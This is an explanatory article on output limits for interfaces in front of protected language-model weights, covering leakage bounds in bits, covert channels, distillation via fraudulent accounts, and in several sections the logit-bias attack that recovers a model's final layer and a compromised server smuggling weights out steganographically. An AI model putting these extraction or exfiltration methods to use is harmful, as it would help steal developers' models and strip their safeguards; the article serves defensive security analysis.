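# Counting the bits that leave: output limits for interfaces in front of protected AI model weights

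## What an interface in front of protected weights lets out

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that the program combines with its input each time it runs. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep this file on guarded servers and let customers and outside researchers send requests instead. Since the server computes every reply from the weights, every reply may carry some information about them. Output limits restrict how many replies a user may have, how long they may be, and how much numerical detail comes with them. These limits bound how fast *protected weights*, which users may query or adapt but may not copy, could leak through the interface.

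One reason to guard weights is the cost of training them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites an estimate of thousands of processor-years of computing for OpenAI's GPT-4, and reported training costs of $78 million for that model and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs, but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, which is harder to keep secret. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave another reason when it tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in 2025: people who obtain the weights can use the model without the safeguards that the company builds around its service.

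Weights are also unusually easy to protect. Most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the weights themselves, so RAND recommends interfaces that resist copying. Research know-how is much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers.

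Instead of the weight file, users get one or more of three services. With inference, they send a prompt and receive text. With scoring, they send a text and receive the probability the model assigns to each piece of it. With fine-tuning, they send examples and get a version of the model adapted to those examples. Software called a *gateway* sits between the users and the servers and checks, formats and counts what passes.

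### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a user sends the prompt "The capital of France is". The server first splits it into tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens, starting with "Chat", "G" and "PT". It also gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English.

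The model turns these tokens into a list of thousands of numbers, its hidden state, and multiplies the list by a final matrix of weights. The result is one *logit*, a raw score, for every token that could come next. The largest of Meta's LLaMA models listed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) turns 8,192 hidden numbers into 32,000 logits.

To see the remaining steps, imagine a vocabulary of only three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 2. The server converts logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function,

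pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. At T = 1 the numbers come out like this:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 0.844 | −0.17 |
| a | 3 | 0.114 | −2.17 |
| located | 2 | 0.042 | −3.17 |

The *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of the probability, so a token that is certain has a log-probability of 0 and unlikely tokens have large negative ones. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so at T = 2 the probability of "Paris" drops to 0.63.

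*Sampling* is the random choice of one token according to these probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes the two usual methods. In the inverse probability transform, the server draws a number between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities down the list, and picks the first token at which the running total exceeds the draw. A draw of 0.50 gives "Paris", and a draw of 0.90 gives "a", since the total only passes 0.90 at the second token. The Gumbel-max trick instead adds random noise to each log-probability and picks the token with the highest sum. Both methods get their randomness from a *seed*, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence of draws. Runs with the same seed can still occasionally produce different text, because processors add numbers in an order that varies with the load, and rounding makes the result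 depend on that order. The server appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the procedure until it reaches a stopping point or a length limit.

More than text comes back. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one widely used interface, lists the fields of a reply:

- the text itself, or a refusal, or a call to an outside tool, in several alternative versions if the user asks for them;
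- on request, the log-probability of each token, and those of up to 20 of the likeliest tokens at each position;
- one of five reasons why the text ended, such as a natural stop or a content filter;
- counts of tokens in the prompt and the answer, with a separate count for reasoning;
- an identifier, a timestamp, the model's name and a fingerprint of the server's configuration.

Not every model supports every option. The user can also influence the calculation, for example with a *logit bias*, a number from −100 to 100 that the server adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling.

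Scoring runs the same calculation on text the user supplies, without sampling. The *API Reference* from Thinking Machines, which sells remote access to model training, describes the output as one 32-bit log-probability for every token of the prompt, plus, on request, a list of the most likely alternatives at each position. A 1,000-token prompt therefore returns at least 32,000 bits of numbers before the model generates any text.

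### One training job, from data to saved adapter

Thinking Machines' training service, *Tinker*, lets users adapt a model that runs on somebody else's machines. It offers open-weight models, so it has no secret base model to protect. But the work would be divided between user and server in much the same way if the weights were protected, and the documentation is unusually detailed about what the server sends back.

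The user runs a short program on an ordinary computer. Its first command sends the server training examples and a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired ones. The server runs the model on the examples and computes the gradients, which indicate how each trainable number should change to reduce the loss. A second command applies the change. The user repeats both commands, perhaps thousands of times, and can sample text from the half-trained model in between.

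This process does not change the protected weights. Tinker trains only an *adapter*, a small set of extra matrices, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* gives the formula as W′ = W + BA. W is an original n × n weight matrix, B is n × r, A is r × n, and r, the rank, is 32 by default. For n = 8,192, the original matrix holds 67 million numbers and the two adapter matrices together hold about 524,000, less than one percent as many.

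Every training step returns data to the user. With the standard loss function, the user receives the log-probability of each target token and the total loss, and so can also use a training job to score text. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. For these models, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput*, the server also reports what fraction of the experts received any tokens and how overloaded the busiest one was. These statistics help the user notice a failing run, but they also describe the base model's internal activity, which a plain text reply does not do directly.

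At the end of training, the user saves the result. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* distinguishes checkpoints for resuming training, for sampling on the service, and for export. Export produces a signed download link for each file. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* describes an earlier version of the process, in which the archive held the adapter's weights and configuration but not the base model.

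A *return channel* is anything a user can observe after a request. The two paths together pass through these:

| Return channel | Inference and scoring | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | sampled tokens, refusals, tool calls | samples from the adapted model |
| Scores | log-probabilities of output tokens, likely alternatives and prompt tokens | log-probabilities of target tokens, loss |
| Files | audio, where the model offers it | the adapter and its configuration |
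| Labels and counts | stop reason, token counts, fingerprint, identifier, timestamp | training metrics, expert statistics, checkpoint size |
| Errors | a prompt over the length limit, for instance | a rejected input, a notice to try again |
| Timing and length | delay, reply length, rhythm of a streamed answer | duration of each step |

The channels differ enormously in how much information they can carry. A stop reason with five possible values carries less than three bits. An adapter for the single matrix above, at 16 bits per number, is a file of about one megabyte, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices.

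### Two attackers

How much a reply reveals about the weights depends on who controls the server. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker can only send requests, and that the server answers each one correctly and reveals nothing else. Such an attacker, an *outside querier*, can learn about the weights only from the model's correct outputs, so they need to choose prompts and settings whose answers are informative, and repeating a request usually adds little.

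Rinberg and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker, who has taken over the inference server, which holds the weights, and works with an outside partner who sends the prompts and collects the replies. A *compromised server* can reply with a piece of the weight file disguised as ordinary text, a practice known as steganography, instead of the model's answer. It can also send a different piece each time it receives the same prompt.

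A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as a coin toss. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits. *Entropy* is the average information in a draw from a given distribution, and for the three tokens above at T = 1 it is 0.76 bits. On an uncompromised server, most of that comes from the random seed, so whether the output is "Paris" or "a" reveals little about the weights. An attacker on a compromised server can instead choose tokens to encode the weight file. If the replies must keep the natural frequencies of the three tokens, each token can carry up to 0.76 bits of the file on average. If nobody checks the frequencies, the attacker can use all three equally often and send log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per token. With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who uses them all equally often can send 16.6 bits per token. In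 general, the number of distinguishable replies limits how much one request can reveal.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs and the checking server are not compromised and that every outgoing message passes through the interface. An attacker who also ran the gateway could falsify the count. Both papers exclude timing by assumption, so their results don't cover what a user could learn from delays.

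### A copy, a few parameters, an imitation

Research papers often use "model extraction" or "model stealing" for quite different losses. The most serious is the loss of a copy of the weights that is complete or close enough to run. Someone who can only query the model from outside seems unlikely to get one. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls complete recovery of the parameters impractical for models with billions of them. A compromised server already has the weights file, so an attacker who controls it only has to get the file out.

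Outsiders can recover some of a model's parameters by querying it. For under $20 in queries, Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates that the answers cannot resolve. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The final matrix is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it holds 8,192 × 32,000 numbers, about 262 million, or 0.4 percent of the total. That is not enough to run the model, but it reveals the model's width, which developers had not disclosed.

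A developer can imitate a model without having its weights by training another model on its outputs. This is called *distillation*, and it is a standard and legitimate way to learn from a stronger model when that model's owner agrees. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The resulting model has different weights but some of the same abilities, and the replies used to train it are the product that paying customers buy.

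### The defender's advantage in size

The defender has a large natural advantage against copying because model weights are far larger than the text an interface returns. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. A page of 500 words takes about 3 kilobytes, or 24,000 bits. Even if an attacker could fill every character of every reply with stolen data, copying the weights would take about 330 million pages. Anthropic relies on the same difference in size when it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

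The advantage shrinks when the service is busy. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model behind an interface that sends out about 1 terabyte a day. An attacker who compromised a server and had free use of that traffic could copy out the whole model in roughly one day. A limit therefore has to account for how long a leak would take as well as how much data leaves. If the leak takes weeks, security staff have a chance to find it, and if it takes years, the model may have lost its value by the time the copy is complete.

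Imitating a model takes far less output than copying its weights. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted had returned a full page, the replies would have totaled 48 gigabytes, about a twentieth of the terabyte. An output limit can therefore make copying the weights impractically slow and still let through enough text to imitate the model.

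## How to count leakage in bits per query

The number of distinguishable replies limits how much one request can reveal. A four-digit PIN is a simple example of how this limit extends to many requests.

There are 10,000 possible PINs, so someone who knows nothing about a PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Suppose they may first ask the owner a yes/no question, such as whether the PIN is below 5000. Either answer leaves 5,000 candidates, so the chance of a correct guess doubles. If they keep halving the range, the chance keeps doubling. After 13 questions it is 8,192 in 10,000, and a 14th question makes a correct guess certain. No other choice of questions does better, because 13 yes/no answers can form only 2¹³ = 8,192 sequences, and the guesser can make only one guess for each.

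### The transcript bound

Suppose that each request has at most R distinguishable replies and that the attacker sends n requests. The complete sequence of replies, called the *transcript*, is a path through a tree in which each reply selects one of at most R branches. An attacker can adapt by choosing each request after seeing the earlier replies, but every request still has at most R possible replies. There are therefore at most Rⁿ possible transcripts.

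The PIN was equally likely to be any of the 10,000 numbers. For a secret with unequal odds, let P(w) be the probability that the weights are w, given everything the attacker knows beforehand, and let V be the largest of these probabilities. V is the chance that the attacker's best guess is right before any request. Let P(t | w) be the probability of transcript t if the weights are w. An attacker who sees t does best to name the w for which P(w) P(t | w) is largest, and over all transcripts the chance of being right is

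V′ = Σₜ max_w P(w) P(t | w) ≤ Σₜ max_w P(w) = (number of transcripts) × V ≤ Rⁿ V.

The first inequality only uses the fact that no probability exceeds 1. If the attacker makes some choices by tossing coins, the bound holds for every outcome of the tosses and so also on average. Taking logarithms gives the rule in bits:

log₂(V′ / V) ≤ n log₂ R.

Each request can therefore add at most log₂ R bits, its *bits per query*.

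The proof puts no conditions on P(t | w), which describes how the server chooses its replies. The bound is therefore the same whether an honest server computes the replies from the model or an attacker inside a compromised server picks them to encode the weight file. It also holds if the attackers have unlimited computing power or have agreed on a code beforehand.

V′ is an average over transcripts, so a lucky attacker can exceed the factor Rⁿ on one occasion. An attacker who asks "Is the PIN 4071?" and hears "yes" goes from a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN to certainty after a one-bit reply. A "yes" comes once in 10,000 attempts, and the chance of guessing the PIN, averaged over both answers, only doubles.

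For a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, the rule gives these minimum numbers of requests:

| Reply | Distinguishable values | Bits per query | Requests to carry 8 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 2 | 1 | 8 trillion |
| one token, vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000 | 16.6 | 482 billion |
| 1,000 tokens, same vocabulary | 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | 16,610 | 482 million |

If the server can also stop early, the shorter texts count too, but there are so few of them compared with the full-length ones that they add only about 0.00001 bits to the last row.

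Rinberg and colleagues prove a version of this bound for a server whose output must pass a checker. In their formal game, an attacker inside the server receives a random string of N bits, which stands for the weights, and must convey it to a partner in one message that the checker accepts. The two may prepare together before the string is drawn. Their chance of success is at most the number of acceptable messages divided by 2^N. This is the transcript bound with V = 2^−N and R counting only the messages the checker accepts. A stricter checker therefore lowers the bits per query without shortening the replies. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) applies the same idea to agreements on the use of AI computing, where one party worries that the other is running undeclared work. The better an inspector can predict each output token from the declared computation,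 the less information about other results the output can carry.

### Why count the best guess

The quantity log₂(V′ / V) is called *min-entropy leakage*. The *min-entropy* of a secret is −log₂ V, which is 13.3 bits for a random PIN and 8 trillion bits for a random terabyte. Leakage is the amount by which the transcript lowers the min-entropy.

Geoffrey Smith argued for this measure in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), when most researchers used mutual information, the average reduction in a secret's Shannon entropy. He argued that the number of bits leaked should help a defender judge how likely an attacker is to guess the secret in one try, and that mutual information often fails to do this.

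Mutual information can be nearly the same for two programs even when one is far more likely to reveal a whole secret. Suppose two programs each handle a random 1,000-bit key. Program A prints the whole key if the key's last three bits are zeros, and otherwise prints "no". Program B always prints the first 125 bits. Mutual information is 125.2 bits for A and 125 for B. But someone who watches A learns the whole key one time in eight, while someone who watches B still has to guess 875 bits. Min-entropy leakage, which is 997 bits for A and 125 for B, reflects this difference. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible replies gives the same two figures, since A can print 2⁹⁹⁷ + 1 different replies and B can print 2¹²⁵.

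Allowing the attacker only one guess makes little difference to the count, even though a thief can test candidate weight files by running them. An attacker with k guesses has at most k times the chance of an attacker with one, so a trillion guesses add at most about 40 bits. That hardly matters for a secret of trillions of bits, although it would matter a great deal for a password.

### Adding up channels, accounts and months

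A reply usually has several parts, such as the text, the stop reason and the token count. If these can take R₁, R₂ and R₃ values respectively, the user can see at most R₁ × R₂ × R₃ combinations. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the defender can work out a ceiling for each part separately and add them. A yes/no answer with one of five stop reasons leaks at most about 1 + 2.3 = 3.3 bits. The sum is still an upper bound if the parts are not independent. If the text always determines the stop reason, for example, fewer combinations occur and the sum overstates the maximum leakage.

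The same argument covers attackers who pool what their accounts receive. If 1,000 accounts receive a million bits each, the pooled record is one long transcript that carries at most a billion bits. The defender does not need to know which accounts belong together, as long as the total covers all of them. A cap per account does not limit the total if an attacker can keep opening accounts. At a million bits each, the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic counted could receive 24 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes.

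An attacker also keeps old replies when a new billing period starts, so a *leakage ledger*, the running total of all these ceilings, has to cover every channel, request and account for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

### Why the total is too high

The rule counts every reply at its maximum, whatever the reply contains. Suppose a user asks an honest server the same question a thousand times and gets the same token each time. The first answer reveals at most 16.6 bits and the other 999 reveal nothing, but the rule counts 16,610 bits in total. The defender can't leave out the repeats, because a compromised server could have answered differently each time. The exception is when a trusted gateway stores the first answer and returns that copy to later requests. The server then can't vary the later replies, so each has only one possible value and carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

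The real leak also falls below the ceiling when questions are badly chosen. Someone who uses 13 questions to ask about 13 individual PINs can hear "yes" at most once, so only 14 transcripts are possible. That gives them a 14 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly, compared with 8,192 in 10,000 for someone who halves the remaining range with each question. Outside queriers are usually closer to the person asking about individual PINs. They cannot ask for the five-billionth bit of the weight file, so they must infer what they can from the model's ordinary answers, most of which depend on the weights in complicated ways. For them the ceiling may be far above the real leak. An attacker who controls the server and can send any reply the gateway allows can come very close to the ceiling.

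This asymmetry is a reason to keep the crude count. A tighter estimate would have to assume something about how the attacker works, and the defender would lose the guarantee if the assumption were wrong.

### Three ways to get the count wrong

The rule requires a complete list of what the user can observe, replies that follow their formats, and a realistic estimate of what the attacker already knows.

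In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. An operating system can block the program from writing the data to a file or sending a message. But the program could also open and close a file while its owner repeatedly tries to open the same file. Many systems refuse to open a file that is already in use, so each attempt gives the owner one bit. Or the program could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program could detect the change in the machine's speed. Lampson classed the file method as a misuse of storage and called the effect on the machine's speed a *covert channel*, a path not intended for communication at all. He thought it necessary to list every channel and block each one, but admitted that there was "not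 likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

A channel left out of the count can account for most of the total. A service that answers only yes or no can leak one bit per query through the answer itself. If its users can also tell 1,000 different delays apart, each reply has 2,000 distinguishable forms and can leak up to 11 bits.

A serial number can serve as a covert channel. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) describes operating systems that number running programs in order. One program can signal to another by starting, or not starting, an additional program, which changes the next number the other receives. The guide puts this channel's capacity at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems and recommends issuing the numbers at random. The request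 identifier in a model's reply could leak information in a similar way, so the gateway should generate it without input from the server that holds the weights.

A fixed format limits leakage only if something enforces it. Lampson gives the example of a bill. The owner of a program has to see what the customer owes, and the program can encode private data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that getting to zero would take much more effort. His estimate depends on somebody checking the form. In a language model's interface, a stop reason with five permitted values can carry 2.3 bits. If the gateway forwards whatever the server writes in that field, a string of 100 lower-case letters can carry 470 bits. Documentation that lists the five values describes how an honest server behaves, so it doesn't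 justify the lower figure. That figure holds only if the gateway rejects every other value or writes the field itself.

The third mistake concerns V. The transcript bound limits the factor by which the attacker's chance can grow, and a small factor is enough for someone who already knows most of the secret. A thief who has seen the first two digits of a four-digit PIN needs seven yes/no answers to find the rest, compared with 14 for the whole PIN.

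For weights, this problem usually arises when a secret model is built on a public one. If the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in the LoRA example is public, a thief can reproduce its rank-32 adaptation with 1/128 of the bits needed to copy a secret matrix of the same size. An old backup or an earlier leak of a closely related model would also reduce the number of bits the thief needs.

An attacker's prior information may also be inaccurate, misleading or outdated, and Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone developed a measure based on min-entropy for this case. A developer can rarely find out what potential thieves believe, so it is safer to assume that they have everything that is public or has leaked before, and to compare the ledger with the size of what remains secret.

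### From blocking channels to limiting their rate

Lampson preferred to make a confined program's output predictable. The customer would determine everything that went into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. He recognised that enforcement could require a lot of resources, and he briefly suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage, which was to bound the channels' capacity.

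The US Department of Defense (1985) put numbers on that alternative in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, a standard for computers that handle classified information. The standard classifies a covert channel's rate as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings under the standard, because closing slow channels often slows the computer for legitimate users. Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that can exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

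The 1993 guide measures the rates with a method close to the one a leakage ledger needs. Other programs on a machine can reduce a covert channel's capacity by as much as 75 percent, but the reduction depends on how busy the machine is, so the analyst should assume that only the sender and the receiver are running. The guide approximates the combined capacity of parallel channels by adding their individual rates. It notes that the Orange Book neither required nor recommended considering such combinations, so a system could have dozens of individually acceptable channels whose combined capacity was unacceptable.

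The guide also warns about relying on logs. They may show that somebody used a channel and roughly how much data went through it, but generally not what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first. A ledger of maximum capacities avoids this problem because it can be kept without recognising stolen data.

The Orange Book's thresholds themselves transfer badly, because a rate only means something in relation to the size of the secret:

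| Secret | Size | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| page of text | 24,000 bits | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| model weights | 8 trillion bits | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

A leak rate that the Department of Defense found alarming for documents would be harmless for a terabyte of weights. But a busy model service sends out data far faster. In Rinberg and colleagues' example, it sends a terabyte a day, or about 93 million bits per second.

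### Keys made large on purpose

Cryptographers have proposed protecting small secrets by making them large. In 2013 Adi Shamir said he would like the Coca-Cola company's secret to be in a terabyte file instead of a kilobyte file, so that malware could not easily send it out. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, worked out how to do this with encryption keys. They assume that the attacker's software is already on the machine and can read the whole key, but can send out only a limited number of bits, perhaps 100 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte key.

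To encrypt a message, the user's software picks perhaps 500 random positions in the large key, reads the bits there, and condenses them into an ordinary short key. The attacker learns the positions but needs all 500 bits. Suppose the attacker has already sent out the first tenth of the large key. Each position has a 0.1 chance of falling in that tenth, and the attacker has to guess the bit if it doesn't, so the chance of getting one bit right is 0.55. The chance of getting all 500 right is about 2⁻⁴³¹.

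Bellare and colleagues found that attackers can do better by leaking a slightly wrong copy of the whole file than an exact copy of part of it. They illustrate this with a 7-bit key, of which 4 bits may leak. If the attacker sends the first four bits, a partner can predict a randomly chosen bit of the key 79 percent of the time. The two can instead agree beforehand on 16 seven-bit patterns, chosen so that every possible key differs from one of them in at most one bit. The attacker then uses the four bits to send the number of the nearest pattern, and the partner is right 87.5 percent of the time.

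For the terabyte key, the best strategy of this kind raises the attacker's chance from 2⁻⁴³¹ to about 2⁻²⁷⁴, which is still hopeless. The best earlier analysis could only guarantee that the chance was below 2⁻⁵, or about 3 percent. To guarantee a chance below 2⁻²⁵⁶, a user would have had to read 24,954 positions per message under the earlier proof, but needs only 468 under the new one. A loose bound is safe, but a developer who sets output limits with one will cut users' replies more than security requires.

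The central assumption also applies to model weights. In both cases the defender accepts that the attacker may control software next to the secret, and relies on a cap on the bits that leave. If ℓ bits leak from a random k-bit key, at least k − ℓ bits of min-entropy remain on average. The transcript bound is the same subtraction applied to weights.

Each bit of a key, however, is an independent coin toss, so the chance of guessing a k-bit key is exactly 2⁻ᵏ, and nobody can compress the key without losing information. Trained weights contain regularities, so they can be compressed, and a thief has to move fewer bits than the file contains. Rinberg and colleagues leave this out of their analysis by modelling the weights as a random string.

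A big key is also of little use until it is almost complete. By Bellare and colleagues' formula, even an attacker who has extracted 90 percent of the key's bits would recover the 500 bits for a given message only about one time in 700. An approximate copy of a model may work nearly as well as the original, so a complete but slightly wrong copy is a much more serious threat to weights than to keys.

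The transcript bound also covers approximate copies if a guess counts as correct whenever the resulting file runs well enough to be useful. Let V be the best chance of producing such a file before sending any requests. The proof goes through as before, and n requests still raise this chance by a factor of at most Rⁿ. But V is no longer 2^(−file size in bits), so the defender has to estimate it by finding out how small a useful copy can be.

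## Logits and log-probabilities

A model's scores for possible next tokens can carry far more bits than the text itself. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 16 bits per logit, the complete list of logits (the *logit vector*) takes 1.6 million bits for every token of the reply. Commercial interfaces return a short list at most. Identifying one of 100,000 tokens takes 17 bits, rounded up, and its log-probability takes another 16. A list of the 20 most likely tokens therefore takes 20 × 33 = 660 bits, compared with about 17 for the chosen token alone.

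A gateway can cut the 660 bits by log₂ 20!, or 61 bits, if it sorts the list itself by a fixed rule, because the order then carries no information.

An attacker who controls the server can fill every one of these fields with pieces of the weight file. For a terabyte of weights and replies of 1,000 tokens, the ceilings are:

| Returned at each position | Bits per position | Bits per reply | Replies to carry 8 trillion bits |
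|---|---|---|---|
| all 100,000 logits | 1.6 million | 1.6 billion | 5,000 |
| top 20 log-probabilities | 660 | 660,000 | 12 million |
| top 5 log-probabilities | 165 | 165,000 | 48 million |
| only the chosen token | 16.6 | 16,600 | 482 million |

An interface that returned full logit vectors would offer almost no protection against a compromised server, because a single customer could send 5,000 requests in a day. An outsider querying an honest server learns much less about the weights, because the logits mostly carry information about the prompt. The outsider can still reconstruct the model's last layer from the logits, almost as efficiently as the ceiling allows.

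### How logits reveal the last layer

Let h be the hidden state, with d numbers, and W the final matrix, with d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit vector is then

z = W·h.

Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with h giving the coefficients. If d is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, the two columns of W span a plane in three-dimensional space, and every logit vector lies on that plane, whatever the rest of the model does. Two logit vectors that aren't multiples of each other are enough to determine the plane, so a third adds no information about it.

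Carlini and colleagues turned this observation into an attack. The attacker sends n different prompts and puts the logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the unknown hidden states. The *rank* of Q, the number of linearly independent columns, grows by one with each new prompt until it reaches its maximum, d, which reveals the model's width.

Because computers round their numbers, the later columns are never exact mixtures of the earlier ones. The attacker therefore looks at the singular values of Q, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. The first d are large and the rest are tiny, so the attacker estimates the width from where the values drop most sharply. Across six open models with widths from 768 to 8,192, the estimate was off by at most one for every model except GPT-2 Small. For that model it was 757 instead of 768, and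 closer inspection showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same decomposition yields the matrix itself up to a change of coordinates, as W·G, where G is an unknown d × d matrix. A model with final matrix W·G and hidden states G⁻¹·h would give exactly the same logits, because (W·G)·(G⁻¹·h) = W·h. To test their copies, Carlini and colleagues calculated the best-fitting G and compared the result with the true weights. The typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

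### The ledger and the last layer

The last layer is a good test of the counting rule because both the size of the secret and the number of replies needed are known. For a model with width 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, W contains 819 million numbers, or 1.31 × 10¹⁰ bits at 16 bits each. An attacker needs 8,192 logit vectors of 1.6 million bits each, which comes to the same total. The totals match because the vectors, placed side by side, form a matrix of the same shape as W, which is the last layer written in other coordinates.

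The ceiling is tight except for the few extra vectors the attacker needs to see that the rank has stopped growing. The whole layer is only 0.16 percent of a 1-terabyte model.

Once the attacker has W·G, any 8,192 suitably chosen logits determine the other 91,808, so a new vector contains at most 131,000 bits that the attacker could not have calculated. The ledger still has to count all 1.6 million bits, as it does for repeated answers, in case the server is compromised.

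### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned full logit vectors. OpenAI's interface returned only the top five log-probabilities, but it also let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose, and a large enough bias brings any token into the top five. In the earlier example, "Paris" has a logit of 5 and "located" has a logit of 2. If the user adds 10 to the logit of "located", its log-probability is 7 higher than that of "Paris". Subtracting the 10 shows that its logit was 3 lower before the bias. With "Paris" as a fixed reference, each query reveals four other logits relative to "Paris".

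For the model with width 8,192, that makes about 205 million queries. The ledger would count 165 bits for each, or 3.4 × 10¹⁰ bits in total, which is 2.6 times the size of W. Much of the excess comes from the token names, which give the user no information because the user chose them.

The researchers tried the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct:

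| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They copied the matrix only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. Ada took fewer than 20 million queries.

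Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, the kind of figure OpenAI had asked the other team not to publish, and said such an investigation would cost under $1,000. OpenAI's servers sometimes gave slightly different scores for the same request, which made the attack more expensive but didn't prevent it. For a model of this size, they estimated that collecting enough full vectors would cost $512 if the scores were stable and $2,724 if each request could return any of four variants.

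They also saw a benefit for users. A model's logit vectors occupy a space that serves as the model's signature, so a customer can use it to check whether a provider has quietly updated or replaced the model. They found no obvious way to block access to this signature without redesigning the model or making the interface considerably less useful, and suggested that providers might prefer to leave that access open.

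OpenAI and Google chose to restrict it when they changed their interfaces, so the prices in the table no longer apply. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped users from requesting log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt, which would have made the attack cheaper. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude now return no probabilities, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returns the top five, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini return the top 20.

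### Showing only the top scores

Returning the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the full vector lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 2,400. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a user can't learn from such a list if they can't influence which tokens appear on it.

Suppose the interface shows the K highest logits out of V, and the lowest of them is τ. Each hidden token has a logit of at most τ, so the hidden tokens together have a probability between 0 and

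U = (V − K)·exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K)·exp(τ)),

where Z is the sum of exp(z) over the visible tokens. U also measures how much two models can differ if both fit the list. It is the largest possible gap between the probabilities they give to the same event.

In the three-token example, a user who sees the logits 5 and 3 for "Paris" and "a" can conclude that the third token has a probability of at most 0.107. The true value is 0.042. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and the same two logits, the hidden tokens could have a combined probability as high as 0.9999.

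Nie and colleagues measured U on a small Qwen3 model they had trained to solve maths problems. U averaged 0.91 for the top 20 logits and was still 0.81 for the top 100. These figures overstate what commercial services hide, because those services usually return log-probabilities. A user can add up the visible probabilities and calculate exactly how much probability is missing, which for the top 20 was only 0.176 on average.

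These limits apply to one list at a time and do not cover users who adapt their queries or exploit patterns across prompts. A user with access to logit bias can force each token into the list in turn, so truncation alone does not protect the last layer. Truncation also does little to prevent imitation. In the same study, student models acquired 12 percent of the teacher's added maths skill from top-K scores and 96 percent from its written answers.

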